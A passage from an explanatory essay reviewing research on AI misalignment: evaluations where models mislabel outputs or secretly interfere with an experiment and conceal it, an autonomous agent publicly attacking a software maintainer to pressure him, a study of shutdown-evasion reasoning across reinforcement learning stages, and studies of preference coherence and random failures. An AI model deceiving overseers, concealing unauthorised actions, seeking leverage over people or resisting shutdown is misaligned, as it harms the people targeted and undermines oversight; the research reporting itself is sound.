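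The result complicates the hope that other values will restrain an AI, because here another value motivated the deception. A model that cared about surveillance, or about the treatment of AI systems, misled the people relying on it because it expected the truth to have bad effects. Models from other companies gave the false label in 1 to 14 per cent of calls in the same version, but this isn't a fair comparison because Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about.

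In another of their scenarios, twelve models were asked to help with an experiment that raised concerns about an AI's welfare. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Many of the other eleven models also stepped in without permission but told the team, and only Kimi K2.6 concealed anything, in one run. Gemini remarked that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, but it concealed its interference about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the rest (4 of 8). Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and adjusted them along the way, so these rates aren't estimates of what happens in ordinary use.

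Outside the laboratory, an autonomous agent had its contribution to a widely used software library rejected, and it published a personal attack on the library's maintainer to make him change his mind. The stakes were low, but the agent treated a person's refusal as an obstacle to its task and looked for leverage over him, which is a small and clumsy case of seeking power over someone.

### Does training on results strengthen the tendency?

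If means-end reasoning causes much of this behaviour, rewarding a model for results might make the behaviour worse. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* using OLMo-3, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The researchers put the same 76 questions to sixteen copies of a small version. A second model judged whether each answer expressed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour.

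Before any training on preferences or results, 25 per cent of the answers did. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, 38 per cent did. The developers then rewarded the model for correct results that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The rate peaked at 46 per cent early in this stage, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. In a larger version of the model, for which Alparslan and colleagues compared only the start and the finish, the rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent.

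The final decline is more reliable than the height of the peak. A second judge model, scoring the same answers, agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of them at the peak but on 88 per cent at the end.

This is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means more talk of resisting shutdown. It is weaker evidence about the case that worries defenders of the argument, which is training on long projects where an interruption would make the model lose its reward. That training could have a different effect, because a model gains nothing on a maths problem by protecting itself or gathering resources, just as AlphaZero gains nothing by doing so in its board games. The questions also measured what the model wrote, and a model can write about evading shutdown without being disposed to do it.

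### Consistent preferences, erratic failures

Defenders often expect more capable systems to become more coherent. *Utility Engineering* tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looking for cycles like the coffee drinker's in their choices. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

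Larger models also gave firmer answers, and their answers depended less on how the researchers framed a comparison. The team treats this as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. But the models had to reply "A" or "B", so the experiment couldn't reveal gaps in their preferences. The preferences a model states when asked may also have little influence on what it does during a task.

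Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at behaviour instead, and asked whether models fail in consistent or random ways. They ran models at least 30 times on most tasks and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

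Suppose each task ends in either success or failure. A model that fails 10 per cent of the time on every task has a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so 90 per cent of its error is incoherent. A model that always fails on one task in ten, and never on the others, has the same overall failure rate, but none of its error is incoherent, and it is the one that looks as if it is pursuing a wrong goal.

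Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini on science questions, programming jobs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This was partly because hard tasks take longer, but the pattern also held across repeated runs of the same task. The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as random as those of the smaller ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

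That would be good news about long schemes to seize power, but it is weaker evidence about short ones. If each run is scored only as a success or a failure, an agent that blackmails someone in 5 per cent of runs of a scenario is rated 95 per cent incoherent, even if it plans the blackmail carefully each time. This is because the measure captures whether a model does the same thing on every run, not whether its actions in a given run have a purpose.

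*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can therefore both be right. A model may rank outcomes consistently when asked, yet fail to act consistently on that ranking over hundreds of steps. How long this inconsistency lasts depends partly on developers. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at a task, or setting a model to reason for longer, made its errors less random. But averaging over attempts doesn't remove a consistent bias towards the wrong result.
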